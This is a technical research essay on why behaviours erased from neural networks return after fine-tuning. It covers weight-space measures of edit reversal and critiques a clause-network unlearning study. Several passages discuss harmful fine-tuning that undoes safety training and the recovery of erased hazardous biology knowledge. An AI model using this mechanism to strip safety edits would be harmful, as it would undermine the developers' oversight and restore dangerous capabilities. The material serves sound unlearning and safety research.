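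Relearning 90 out of 100 associations should repair 90% of the average damage to the other ten in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000 weights. Stone and Jupp therefore suggest that pruning unused connections would strengthen the effect.

At least some improvement is also more certain in larger networks, provided the number of associations grows with the number of weights. If each set has half as many associations as the network has weights, Stone and Jupp's lower bound on the chance of improvement is about 90% for 100 weights and 99% for 1,000. Their proof does not require A1 and A2 to follow a common rule.

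They also proved that learning a new set of associations, A3, cannot produce a larger expected improvement in A1 than relearning A2, if A3 is the same size and comes from the same distribution. The linear derivation shows why. When w0 does not already give the right answers on the fine-tuning data, the update becomes

U = U0 − PE

where U0 is the update that the same training would have produced from w0. New material still removes PE, but it also adds U0, which has no particular connection to the erased item.

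In the two-weight example, if the right answer to the fine-tuning item is 0.5 higher than the answer w0 gives, the squared error on the erased item after training is 0.12. If the right answer is 0.5 lower, the error is 0.88. The average is 0.50, compared with 0.41 when the fine-tuning item was familiar. An experimenter could isolate the directed part of the update by giving the original and erased models the same training and subtracting one update from the other. In a linear network, the difference is exactly −PE.

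### When moving back makes things worse

Relearning one set of associations, A2, harms performance on the other, A1, instead of helping it when forgetting has shrunk the weights towards zero. Stone and Jupp proved in 2008 that if forgetting changes the learned weights w0 to w1 = r·w0, with r between 0 and 1, relearning A2 raises the expected error on A1 by an amount proportional to (1 − r)². In their simulations with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, this increase in error grew as predicted when they shrank the weights further.

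The projection explains this too. Shrinking makes the edit E = −(1 − r)w0, so relearning A2 adds back (1 − r)Pw0. The vector Pw0 is the part of the original weights that lies in the span of A2's inputs. The answers to A2 determine it completely, and it contains no information about the answers to A1. Adding it back changes the network's outputs on A1 by amounts unrelated to the right answers, which increases the squared error on average.

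For example, let the two items have the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the right answer to the second be 1. If the right answer to the first is also 1, the original weights are (1, 0.5). Halving them gives the first item a squared error of 0.25, and relearning the second lowers this to 0.04. If the right answer to the first is −1, the original weights are (−1, 2). Halving these also gives the first item an error of 0.25, but relearning the second raises it to 0.64. If 1 and −1 are equally likely to be the right answer to the first, relearning the second raises the average error on the first from 0.25 to 0.34.

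In one case the error rises to 0.64 even though the distance to the original weights falls from 1.12 to 1.00. Training can therefore undo part of an edit and still make the lost behaviour worse, depending on which part it undoes.

### Deliberate edits

Whether relearning helps depends on how the forgetting happened. Deliberate erasure differs from both isotropic noise and uniform shrinkage because a developer chooses the edit to change particular answers. The pull towards recovery could therefore be much stronger or much weaker than in Stone and Jupp's networks.

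If an edit to a modern language model were isotropic noise, fine-tuning would repair very little of the damage. In a model with eight billion weights, even fine-tuning data that fixed ten million independent output values would span only about 0.1% of the directions in weight space. By the n2/n rule, the training would repair about the same share of the damage.

Gradient ascent produces a very different kind of edit. In a linear network, each step adds a multiple of an input from the forget set, so the whole edit lies in the span of the erased inputs. How much of it fine-tuning removes depends on how far that span overlaps with the span of the fine-tuning inputs, whatever the total number of weights. For a single erased item, if c is the cosine from the derivation, the share of the squared error that remains after fine-tuning on familiar material is

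(1 − c²)²

About 98% of the error remains when c = 0.1, and less than 4% remains when c = 0.9. The error can never rise in this case, though it can after noise or shrinkage. A crude edit aimed directly at the erased item is therefore well suited to directed recovery, provided the fine-tuning inputs overlap with that item.

Training on a retain set reduces the edit's effect on the retained inputs. If it removes that effect completely, later training on those inputs has nothing to repair. Directed recovery should therefore be strongest after fine-tuning on material that the erasure damaged by accident. An auditor could look for such material by measuring the loss on candidate datasets before and after erasure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes a disagreement among researchers about whether shared topics or shared sentence forms matter more for recovery in language models.

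Shared weights alone do not guarantee that training on some material will restore the rest. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on a sequence of 100 documents, repeated five times. The loss on each document rose as the model trained on others. When the order was fixed, the loss began to fall again shortly before the document's next turn, but when the order was reshuffled on each pass, the loss on the tracked document kept rising until it came round again. Training on other material can therefore keep damaging a memory even when one set of weights stores everything. The experiment is not a direct test of erasure, because the model was still learning the documents and had not started from weights that fitted them all.

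## What parallel and orthogonal update components can show

In a linear network, a formula gives the part of an edit that later training removes. No such formula exists for a full-sized language model, but anyone who has its original, erased and fine-tuned weights can measure how much of the edit remains. They can do this by comparing the directions and lengths of the edit E and the recovery update U as vectors in weight space.

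### Splitting the update

The parallel component of U lies along the line through E, and the orthogonal component is the rest of U:

U∥ = (U·E / ‖E‖²) E

U⊥ = U − U∥

The parallel fraction is ‖U∥‖/‖U‖, the measure that Kodama and colleagues use. It equals the cosine of the angle between U and −E with the sign dropped. The signed cosine is positive when U points back towards the original weights and negative when it points further away. The reversal fraction, which Glass and colleagues use, also takes the lengths into account:

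R = −(U·E) / ‖E‖² = cos(U, −E) × ‖U‖ / ‖E‖

If the cosine is 0.6 and the update U is half as long as the edit E, then R = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the update cancels 30% of the edit. The orthogonal component is 0.8 times as long as U, because the squares of the parallel and orthogonal components' fractions of U's length add up to 1. With a cosine of 0.1, the orthogonal component is 99.5% as long as U.

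The distance that remains between the fine-tuned and the original weights, as a share of the edit's length, is

‖E + U‖ / ‖E‖ = √((1 − R)² + ‖U⊥‖² / ‖E‖²)

The table applies these measures to four possible updates after the edit E = (−1, 0).

| Update U | Parallel fraction | Signed cosine with −E | Reversal fraction | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
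| (0.01, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 4.9) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.9 |

The updates (0.01, 0) and (−0.5, 0) both have a parallel fraction of 1, the highest possible value, but the first undoes 1% of the edit and the second makes the edit 50% larger. A researcher who reports only the parallel fraction therefore cannot claim that training reversed any of the edit, let alone most of it.

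The update (1, 4.9) has a low parallel fraction but cancels the edit completely. Its orthogonal component leaves the weights nearly five times as far from the original as they were after erasure. Distance from the original weights is therefore a poor substitute for the reversal fraction.

The cosine and the parallel fraction also depend on which weights are included. Many edits change only a few of a model's matrices, while later training changes all of them. E is zero in the unedited matrices, so U's entries there add nothing to U·E and don't change the reversal fraction. But they make U longer, which lowers both the cosine and the parallel fraction. If U is as long in the unedited matrices as in the edited ones, including them divides the cosine by about 1.4.

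A small reversal fraction can still be enough to restore a behaviour if the erasure was shallow. Suppose erasure lowered the behaviour's margin from 4 to −1, and the margin changes linearly along the edit. Cancelling just over 20% of the edit would then raise the margin above zero and bring the behaviour back.

### What chance produces

Two unrelated vectors are rarely at exactly 90 degrees to each other, so the parallel fraction is usually above zero even when U has nothing to do with E. If U is equally likely to point in any direction in a space of n dimensions, the cosine u has the density

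f(u) = Γ(n/2) / (√π Γ((n−1)/2)) × (1 − u²)^((n−3)/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) gives a proof. Averaging u over this density without its sign gives the parallel fraction expected by chance:

mean |cos| = Γ(n/2) / (√π Γ((n+1)/2))

For large n this is about 0.8/√n.

| Entries in each vector | Mean parallel fraction by chance | Value that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
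|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 8 billion | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |

A parallel fraction of 0.5 can easily arise by chance between vectors with four entries, but is extremely unlikely to between vectors with 4,096. Averaging over many pairs of four-entry vectors doesn't remove this chance effect, because the average for unrelated directions approaches 0.42 rather than zero. Signed cosines do average out to zero when the directions are unrelated, which is another reason to keep the sign.

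Researchers can compute a cosine for a single neuron, a matrix or a whole model, but they need to compare it with the chance level for the same unit. *AsFT* compares the direction of safety training in a Llama 2 model with the updates from harmful fine-tuning. The cosine averaged 0.0006, against 0.0085 for random directions. The formula for the chance level gives 0.0085 for vectors of about 8,800 entries, but only about 0.00001 for a single vector of all seven billion weights in the model. *AsFT* treats the lower cosine for harmful updates as evidence that safety training gives weight space a special structure. This evidence is weak, because unrelated directions also produce a cosine near zero.

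The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real updates are more concentrated. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) replaced the fine-tuning updates of models for satellite data with random matrices of the same size. The real updates to the attention layers averaged 0.61 on a score that is higher when an update spreads over more directions, while the random ones averaged 0.88. The real updates also disturbed the strongest directions of the original matrices much more than the random ones did. If E and U both tend to fall within the same 100 directions, their parallel fraction will average about 0.08 by chance, however many weights the model has.

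Updates can overlap for reasons unrelated to the erased behaviour. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, the main directions of safety training, harmful fine-tuning and training on mathematics all overlapped more than random directions would. In models that had received general alignment training, the largest overlap was between the harmful and the mathematical updates. A cosine above the random level is therefore not enough to show that training reversed a particular edit. It would be better to compare that cosine with the one between the same update and an edit that erased something else.

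### Different weights, same behaviour

Even a perfectly measured reversal fraction describes the weights and not what the network does with them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry as a transformation g of the weights θ that leaves the output unchanged for every input x:

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x)

One such symmetry comes from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by four and dividing its outgoing weights by four does not change the output.

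Consider a network with one ReLU unit, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2. For positive inputs, it doubles the input. Erasure lowers the outgoing weight to 0.5, so the network now halves the input. Later training raises the incoming weight from 1 to 4. The product of the weights is again 2, so the network behaves exactly as it did originally for every input, even though the outgoing weight is still 0.5. The edit was (0, −1.5) and the update was (3, 0), so the parallel fraction and the reversal fraction are both zero despite the full recovery.

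Large networks with different weights can also behave the same way. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 models trained on one mathematical task agreed with each other on 99.2% of test predictions on average, although their weights differed greatly. For some simple types of network, researchers can directly compare the functions that networks compute. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) does this for bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of inputs, by comparing the polynomials the layers compute.

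Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, measured behaviour and weights separately in deliberately damaged models. They added a known fault to a few weight matrices, which made the models fail at completing sentences with the right adjective, such as "cold" or "hot". The fault stands in for the edit. Because they had kept the original weights, they could calculate the exact remaining distance from those weights, which they call the weight error.

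One of their repairs, projection, estimates the direction of the fault and removes everything in the selected weights that points along it, including whatever the original weights had in that direction. In their example, a column of original weights (1, 2) receives a fault of (3, 0) and becomes (4, 2). Projection turns it into (0, 2), which removes the fault but also the original 1. The repair (−4, 0) has a parallel fraction of 1 and a reversal fraction of 1.33, so it overshoots and leaves a weight error a third the size of the fault.

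They also trained adapters, which are small additions to a model whose own weights stay fixed during training. A LoRA adapter amounts to a simple change in a weight matrix, while a LoReFT-style adapter changes the activations. The table gives averages over three faults in two of their models.

| Repair | SmolLM2 accuracy | SmolLM2 weight error | Qwen2.5 accuracy | Qwen2.5 weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
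| Original model | 75.0% | 0 | 76.6% | 0 |
| Damaged, no repair | 2.1% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Projection | 74.5% | 0.07 | 76.6% | 0.06 |
| LoRA adapter | 87.0% | 1.01 | 89.6% | 1.18 |
| LoReFT-style adapter | 70.3% | 1.00 | 94.3% | 1.00 |

Projection restored nearly all the accuracy and brought the weights close to their original values, but not all the way back. The weights ended up further from the originals when the fault covered four layers of SmolLM2. In that case, a projection chosen by another language model raised accuracy from 3% to 77%, slightly above the original level, but left a weight error of 0.26.

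The adapters are stronger evidence because they restored the behaviour while the weights stayed at least as far from the original as the fault had put them. But the LoRA figures alone don't prove that the fault remained intact. An update as long as the fault, with a cosine of 0.3, would cancel 30% of it and also leave an error of 1.18. The LoReFT-style adapter is a clearer case because it leaves the faulty weights unchanged.

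This is evidence that behaviour can return by another route, but not that unrelated training will restore it. Bolla and colleagues trained the adapters on 32 examples of the task they then tested, which counts as relearning. The LoRA adapter also made SmolLM2 worse elsewhere, raising its perplexity on technical sentences from 66 to 184.

### Applying one component at a time

To find out whether undoing the edit caused the recovery, an experimenter can build two models from the erased one, w1 + U∥ and w1 + U⊥, and test both. If the behaviour returns only with the parallel component, partial reversal of the edit caused it. If it returns only with the orthogonal component, the update restored the behaviour without reversing the edit. The experimenter should check the sign of U∥ first, since a parallel component that moves the weights further in the edit's direction is unlikely to cause recovery.

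The size of a component does not reliably indicate its effect. In many networks the gradient lies mostly within a few directions in which the loss curves steeply. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports that networks could not be trained when each update kept only the component within these steep directions, but learned about as well as usual when each update kept only the rest. *BSFA* (2025) reports that when the two components were scaled separately, the component within the steep directions mainly affected how stable training was, and the rest mainly affected how fast the network learned.

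*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* comes closest to the split test. The edit is the weight change from alignment training, which suppresses harmful answers, and the recovery update comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples. For each weight matrix, the paper identifies the main directions of the alignment change and adds back only the part of the recovery update that lies within them. As a control, it does the same with random directions.

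The update was no more concentrated in the alignment directions than in the random ones, so the two parts were equally large. But the part within the alignment directions made the models more harmful than the random part did. Similarly, when the update came from training on mathematics, the part within the alignment directions improved the models' mathematics more than the random part did. The alignment directions therefore seem to be ones in which any change has a large effect, rather than ones specific to safety.

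A second experiment removed those directions from an update made by training on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast. The same could happen in a split test of an erasure, so an experimenter who finds that U∥ restores the erased behaviour should also check how it affects other behaviours.

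Unlike a true split test, these experiments used many directions at once, and a change within those directions can strengthen the alignment training as well as undo it. The experiments show that the directions matter, but not whether harmful fine-tuning works by reversing the edit.

*AsFT* intervenes during training instead of afterwards, by penalising the part of the update orthogonal to the alignment direction. When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests after ordinary training and 4.0% after training with the penalty. Accuracy on the main task differed by no more than 0.2 points. This suggests that the orthogonal part causes most of the harm. But the orthogonal part probably makes up most of the update, so the penalty may work partly by keeping the whole update small.

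The two components in the split test can also depend on each other. In the network with one ReLU unit, suppose later training changes the erased weights from (1, 0.5) to (2, 1), which restores the original multiplier of 2. The parallel component alone gives weights of (1, 1), and the orthogonal component alone gives (2, 0.5), so the multiplier is 1 in both cases. If the behaviour appears only above a multiplier of 1.5, neither component restores it alone, but together they restore it fully. An experimenter should therefore test the erased model, the fully fine-tuned model and the two split models, and report any part of the recovery that needs both components.

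*A Deafening Silence* (2026) found this kind of dependence in language models that had forgotten old abilities while learning new ones. Much of the change in their weights for unused words followed one shared direction. Subtracting that component recovered at most 4.6% of what the models had forgotten, and subtracting all of it damaged the new learning because other parts of the update compensated for it. In one model, halving the entire update recovered 81% of what had been forgotten but lost 30% of the new learning.

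### Random changes of the same length

Each component needs its own random-noise control of the same norm. If U has a cosine of 0.1 with −E, its parallel component, U∥, is a tenth as long as U, so noise as long as U would be too large for a fair comparison with U∥. The experimenter should add random noise as long as U∥ to one set of copies of the erased model, and random noise as long as U⊥ to another.

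Experimenters also need to say whether they match the total length of the noise or its size per weight, because a control that looks strong by one measure can be negligible by the other. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) shows that with a fixed amount of noise per weight, the amount that falls along a given useful direction doesn't depend on how many weights the model has. With a fixed total length, that amount shrinks as the model grows.

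The location of the noise in the network also matters. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) describes a control that shuffles the entries of each update across the whole network and randomly flips some of their signs, which keeps the update's length exactly the same. But the shuffling can move much of the change into other layers, including a final layer irrelevant to the comparison. The paper therefore adds a second control that keeps the change within the same layers and sets of weights.

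*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) made this comparison on activations rather than weights. It took 72 altered inputs on which a language model had failed and moved the activations in one layer halfway back to their values on the unaltered input. This rescued 51.4% of the failures. Random changes of the same length rescued 2.8%, and random changes at right angles to the correction rescued 1.6%. Direction mattered more than length, but calculating the correction required the activations that had produced the right answer. Later training has no such access to the original weights, so the result shows how well a directed change can work, but not that training produces one.

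### A model that never had the behaviour

Some of the recovery may be new learning, which neither the geometry nor the random controls can detect. A comparison model trained from scratch without the erased material, like the one in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, can account for this new learning if it receives the same fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes the ideal case, in which such a model doesn't acquire the erased content.

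Comparing the erased model with one trained from scratch works for behaviour but not for weights. The model trained from scratch usually ends up in a different part of weight space, where the direction of the erasure edit E has no special meaning. Suppose fine-tuning raises the erased model's score by 40 points and the comparison model's by 10. About 30 points then need an explanation other than new learning. If U∥, the part of the update parallel to E, raises the erased model's score by only 8 points when applied alone, then reversing the edit accounts for little of the recovery, and most of it must depend on the orthogonal component.

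## The two-layer network experiment: updates that retrace the edit

Kodama and colleagues compared recovery updates with erasure edits in networks small enough for a person to read the information stored in their weights. Nearly all the updates lay along the line of the edit, which the researchers took as evidence for directed recovery.

### Formulas made of clauses

The networks learned to evaluate logical formulas such as

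(x6 AND x15 AND x11 AND x10) OR (x9 AND x3 AND x0 AND x7) OR (x12 AND x5 AND x2 AND x4) OR (x14 AND x1 AND x13 AND x8)

Each x is a true-or-false variable. Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if all the variables in at least one clause are true. A clause stands in for a concept in a larger model. To erase a clause, the developer makes the network stop recognising inputs that satisfy it but keep recognising inputs that satisfy the others.

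Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) developed combinatorial interpretability, the method for reading such networks, in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. The method sorts a network's weights and biases by sign and looks for patterns among them. In their theory, the inputs to one feature share a code, a distinctive pattern of weights across many neurons. A clause therefore appears in the first layer as a block of related weights that a researcher can identify.

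The first layer contains two kinds of neuron. Positive neurons push the output towards "true" when they detect a clause, and one neuron often covers several clauses. Negative neurons push it towards "false" and correct the positive neurons' false alarms. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) describes the typical codes in similar networks with four-variable clauses. The typical code has four positive weights in a positive neuron, and one positive and three negative weights in a negative neuron.

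Suppose a positive neuron covers clauses A and B, with a weight of 1 on each of their eight variables and a bias of −3, and counts a true variable as 1 and a false one as 0. If all four of A's variables are true, the total is 4 − 3 = 1 and the neuron responds. If only three are true, the total is 0 and it doesn't. But the neuron also responds when three variables from A and one from B are true, although neither clause is satisfied. A negative neuron with a weight of 1 on that variable of B and −1 on B's other three would then also have a total of 1, cancelling the positive neuron's incorrect response. If B is fully satisfied, the negative neuron's total is −2, so it outputs 0 and doesn't cancel the positive neuron's correct response.

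### Erasing and retraining

Kodama and colleagues used 13 scenarios, each with four to eight clauses of four to eight variables. They erased one clause in nine scenarios and two in the other four. In one set of formulas, every clause had its own variables, for a total of 16 to 64. In another, the erased clause (the target) shared some variables with the remaining clauses (the controls).

The researchers used gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation to erase the targets. They tuned each method on the smallest scenario, choosing the settings that reduced detection of the target to zero while keeping detection of the control clauses as high as possible. Gradient ascent took 70 training steps. The task vector came from 50 steps, and they subtracted it in full.

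They then fine-tuned the erased networks on 10,000 examples drawn from the target clause, from the other clauses, or from all of them. To measure detection of a clause, they presented 2,000 inputs that satisfied only that clause and counted how many the network recognised. A run counted as a recovery if detection of the target reached 80% within the training limit of 60. The table lists each median, followed by the share of runs that never reached 80%.

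| Erasure | Fine-tuning data | Separate variables | Shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Target | 10; 0% | 5; 0% |
| Task vector | Non-target | 14; 17% | 6; 0% |
| Task vector | All | 10; 0% | 6; 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Target | 7; 0% | 6; 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Non-target | 37; 54% | 25; 17% |
| Gradient ascent | All | 9; 0% | 8; 0% |
| Distillation | Target | 17; 0% | 14; 0% |
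| Distillation | Non-target | none; 100% | 59; 94% |
| Distillation | All | none; 100% | none; 100% |

The paper measures recovery time in a unit it sometimes calls steps and sometimes epochs (full passes through the training data). The reported weight changes suggest that the unit is epochs. After task-vector erasure, a typical update to one clause's weights in one neuron had a length of 0.18. At the stated learning rate of 0.0002, plain gradient descent could move those few weights that far in 60 steps only if the gradient had an average length of 15, which is implausibly large for this task.

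The medians can make recovery look easier than it was. More than half of the gradient-ascent runs with separate variables never recovered from non-target training, so 37 can only be the median of the runs that did.

The distilled networks are a useful comparison because their training never included the target. Training on non-target clauses almost never taught them the target, so new learning explains little of the recovery in the other networks. By Deeb and Roger's criterion, the other networks restored the clause rather than relearning it. Even training on all the clauses together failed to teach the distilled networks the target within the limit. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the distilled networks' new encoding had little room for another clause.

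This contrast doesn't favour either explanation, however. Distillation left the weights far from the originals, so random drift would predict failure too.

### The direction of the updates

To distinguish random drift from directed recovery, Kodama and colleagues split the networks' weights into small vectors, one for each combination of neuron and clause. Each vector has one weight per variable in the clause, for example four or eight. They then calculated the parallel fraction for each vector.

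The table gives the average results after fine-tuning on non-target clauses.

| Erasure | Neurons | Clause | Update length, separate | Update length, shared | Parallel fraction, separate | Parallel fraction, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Positive | Target | 0.18 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Task vector | Positive | Control | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Task vector | Negative | Target | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
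| Task vector | Negative | Control | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | Positive | Target | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | Positive | Control | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | Negative | Target | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | Negative | Control | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Across all three kinds of fine-tuning data, the averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 after task-vector erasure and from 0.71 to 1.00 after gradient ascent. The lowest averages were for control clauses after gradient ascent. The lengths of the updates did not differ significantly between positive and negative neurons or between target and control clauses.

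Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery is "not well explained by random-like drift alone", so random change may still contribute. Their closing summary is stronger and attributes recovery to a tendency to restore the original encoding.

The cautious conclusion is justified if random drift means movement equally likely in every direction. In vectors of four to eight entries, such movement would give an average parallel fraction between 0.29 and 0.42, well below the reported figures. The stronger conclusion needs evidence that the updates pointed back towards the original weights and that this movement caused the recovery.

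### Why the updates might line up anyway

The objections below are not in the paper. The most serious is that the task's structure could make the edit and the update line up even if nothing pulls the weights back.

As in the linear network, training on an example changes each weight in proportion to the input that it multiplies. *RepSelect* (2026), which concerns erasure in language models, writes this rule as

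ΔW = g ⊗ a

Here a is the list of inputs to a layer, g is the list of gradients at its outputs, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. In a single neuron, the weights on all the variables that are true in an example therefore change by the same amount.

The developer erases a clause using examples that satisfy it, so all the clause's variables are true in every example. If the clause has four variables, each erasing step changes their four weights in a given neuron by the same amount, so the edit to these weights lies along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). This holds whether the developer uses gradient ascent or a task vector.

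Later training on other clauses is likely to move the same weights along the same line. The target's variables now appear only as distractions, true in some examples and false in others. If the clauses have separate variables, nothing in the data distinguishes one of the target's variables from another, so their weights should change by nearly equal amounts over 10,000 examples, at least in a positive neuron where those weights are already similar.

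Because the parallel fraction ignores the sign, the edit and update would line up perfectly even if the update suppressed the clause further.

Small differences between the variables would hardly affect the result. An update of (0.10, 0.09, 0.11, 0.10) still has a parallel fraction above 0.99. The chance levels of 0.29 to 0.42 assume that the weights can move independently, so they are too low a standard for these networks.

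The reported distances between the original and erased weights are consistent with an edit of this kind. After gradient ascent, the cosine distance in positive neurons was zero to three decimal places. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it measures changes in direction but not length. If four equal weights all fall from 1 to 0.7, the cosine distance is exactly zero. A very small edit would also give a distance near zero, so this figure cannot distinguish between the two.

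Control clauses that share variables with the target can be used to check whether updates follow the edit or move all the weights equally. The shared variables are true in every erasing example, while the clause's other variables are true only some of the time, so erasure should change the shared variables' weights more. If a clause has four variables, one of them shared, and the other three weights change 30% as much as the shared one, the edit lies along (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). An update that retraced this edit would have a parallel fraction of 1, while an equal change to all four weights would have a parallel fraction of 0.84.

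After gradient ascent and non-target training, sharing variables lowered the fraction for control clauses from 0.96 to 0.77 in negative neurons and from 0.99 to 0.83 in positive neurons. The fraction for target clauses, whose variables were all true during erasure, stayed at 0.98. This pattern is more consistent with an update that moves all the weights about equally than with one that retraces the edit.

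It is only suggestive, because the 30% is an invented figure and plain gradient training should also produce somewhat uneven updates when variables are shared. After task-vector erasure, the fractions for control clauses with shared variables were still 0.96 and 0.97.

Negative neurons are also a problem for the symmetry argument. If they have the codes that Bebchuk and Shavit describe, one variable in a clause has a positive weight and the rest have negative weights. The neuron then responds to only some combinations of variables, so training could change the weights by different amounts. Yet the parallel fractions in negative neurons were about as high as in positive ones, so symmetry may explain only part of the result.

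### Alignment without recovery

The high scores for control clauses also complicate the case for directed recovery. Training on control clauses rewards repairs to their weights, but the erased clause's weights moved about as far and lined up with the edit about as well. Directed recovery could explain this if the edit disturbed features that all the clauses share, but so could a general shift in the weights. The control clauses would have been more informative if their scores had differed from the target's.

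The two sets of results also show that a parallel fraction near 1 doesn't guarantee recovery. With separate variables, 54% of the gradient-ascent runs failed to recover from non-target training. After the same training, the target clause's parallel fraction averaged 0.98 in negative neurons and 0.99 in positive neurons. If these averages cover the same runs, even the failed runs must have averaged about 0.96 or more, because the fraction can't exceed 1.

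Some of those runs may have moved towards the original weights without going far enough. Kodama and colleagues report the length of the update but not of the edit, so readers cannot calculate the reversal fraction. An update of length 0.18 in the direction opposite to the edit would undo 90% of an edit of length 0.2, but only 9% of one of length 2.

The clause could also return in a different neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit removed three quarters of the first-layer weights in one trained network, reset the remaining quarter to their starting values and trained it again. The network regained an accuracy of 0.963, compared with 0.978 originally, but its codes were arranged differently. During retraining, one clause's code moved from a crowded neuron to another neuron.

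The parallel fraction could miss such a move. Suppose erasure lowers each of a clause's four weights from 1 to 0.4 in one neuron and from 0.5 to 0.4 in another. Later training lowers them to 0.3 in the first neuron and raises them to 1 in the second. Both neurons have a parallel fraction of 1 and the clause is detectable again, but the larger part of the edit, in the first neuron, has grown.

Changes outside the first-layer weights also matter. For example, a positive neuron with a bias of −3 and a weight of 0.7 on each of a clause's four variables does not respond when all four are true, because the weights total 2.8, which is just too low. Raising the bias to −2 restores the response without changing the weights, but the neuron then also responds weakly when only three of the variables are true.

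Such a network might reach 80% detection partly by outputting "true" more readily. Kodama and colleagues measured false positives, the inputs that satisfy no clause but that the network labels "true", but their tables don't include them. It is somewhat reassuring that the distilled networks failed, because a general shift towards "true" might have raised their detection too. But their weights were very different, so they may have needed larger changes.

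### Evidence from recovery rates

The speed of recovery is separate evidence for directed recovery, because it does not depend on the parallel fraction. If training restores an erased clause through shared features, recovery should be faster when the clauses have more variables in common. With shared variables, the median recovery time on non-target clauses fell from 14 to 6 after task-vector erasure and from 37 to 25 after gradient ascent. The failure rates fell from 17% to zero and from 54% to 17%, respectively.

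Part of this improvement may reflect easier training in general. Sharing variables also halved the task-vector networks' recovery time when they trained on the target itself, from 10 to 5. For gradient ascent, this time fell only from 7 to 6, so easier training is a less convincing explanation for the large fall in its failure rate.

The erasures may also have been shallower in the networks with shared variables. In negative neurons, the cosine distance between the original and erased weights after task-vector erasure was 0.007 with shared variables and 0.017 without them. After gradient ascent, it was 0.001 with them and 0.002 without. A shallower erasure would also recover more easily under random drift. The effect of sharing is good evidence that overlap matters, but an experimenter would need to match the depth of the erasures to be sure.

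The choice of fine-tuning data mattered much more after gradient ascent than after task-vector erasure. Task-vector networks recovered almost as quickly from non-target examples as from target examples, and the target's weights moved about as far in both cases. Either random drift or directed recovery could explain this. After gradient ascent, non-target training moved those weights about two thirds as far as target training did, but the median recovery took five times as long and more than half the runs failed. Random drift does not easily explain so large a gap, although the unequal distances prevent a clean comparison.

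Keeping the edit away from shared features is another way to test their importance. *RepSelect* does this in a language model with eight billion weights by confining the edit to directions specific to the forget set. Erasure lowered the probability of correct answers to hazardous biology questions from 16% to 2%. Further training on general biology text raised it to no more than 2.1%, and training on unrelated encyclopaedia text left it at 2.0%. Directed recovery predicts this resistance, but the ordinary method lowered the probability only to 13.7%, so the comparison doesn't show how an edit to shared features would behave if it lowered the probability as far.

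### Controls that could settle the question

The most directly relevant control missing from the experiment is a norm-matched random perturbation. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a convenient recipe, which draws Gaussian noise for each layer and scales it to a fixed fraction of the length of that layer's weights. For the clause networks, the experimenter would scale it to the length of the recovery update instead:

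w_noisy = w1 + ‖U‖ × Z / ‖Z‖

Z is the random draw, and the calculation treats each layer separately. Even if the noisy copies rarely recovered, a defender of the random-drift explanation could object that real training, unlike ordinary noise, moves all of a clause's weights together.

A second random control would answer that objection. The experimenter takes the actual update and, for each neuron and clause, randomly keeps or reverses its sign. Every vector keeps its length and its parallel fraction, but about half now point the opposite way. If these changes restore the clause as reliably as the real update does, the experimenter has learned nothing about the cause from the update's alignment with the edit. Recovery depends on the signs if only the real update restores the clause.

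Researchers should also report signed cosines for the clause networks, along with the length of the edit. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) made this signed comparison in language models from which hazardous knowledge had been erased. After fine-tuning, the total weight change from a common erasure method had shifted against its original direction, while the change from the paper's own, more resistant method stayed closer to the original direction.

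The experimenter would then need to know how much reversal is enough, and could find out by testing networks on the straight line between the original and erased weights, w0 + tE, as t rises from 0 to 1. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) did this with language models and found that forgetting appeared only after the weights had moved a certain distance. On one benchmark, the models stopped repeating text word for word before they lost the knowledge in it.

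If detection in a clause network first passes 80% at t = 0.9 as the weights move back from their erased values, undoing 10% of the edit is enough to restore the clause. An update that undoes 30% could then restore it through reversal alone. If the network recovers after training has undone only 1%, something other than reversal must explain most of the recovery.

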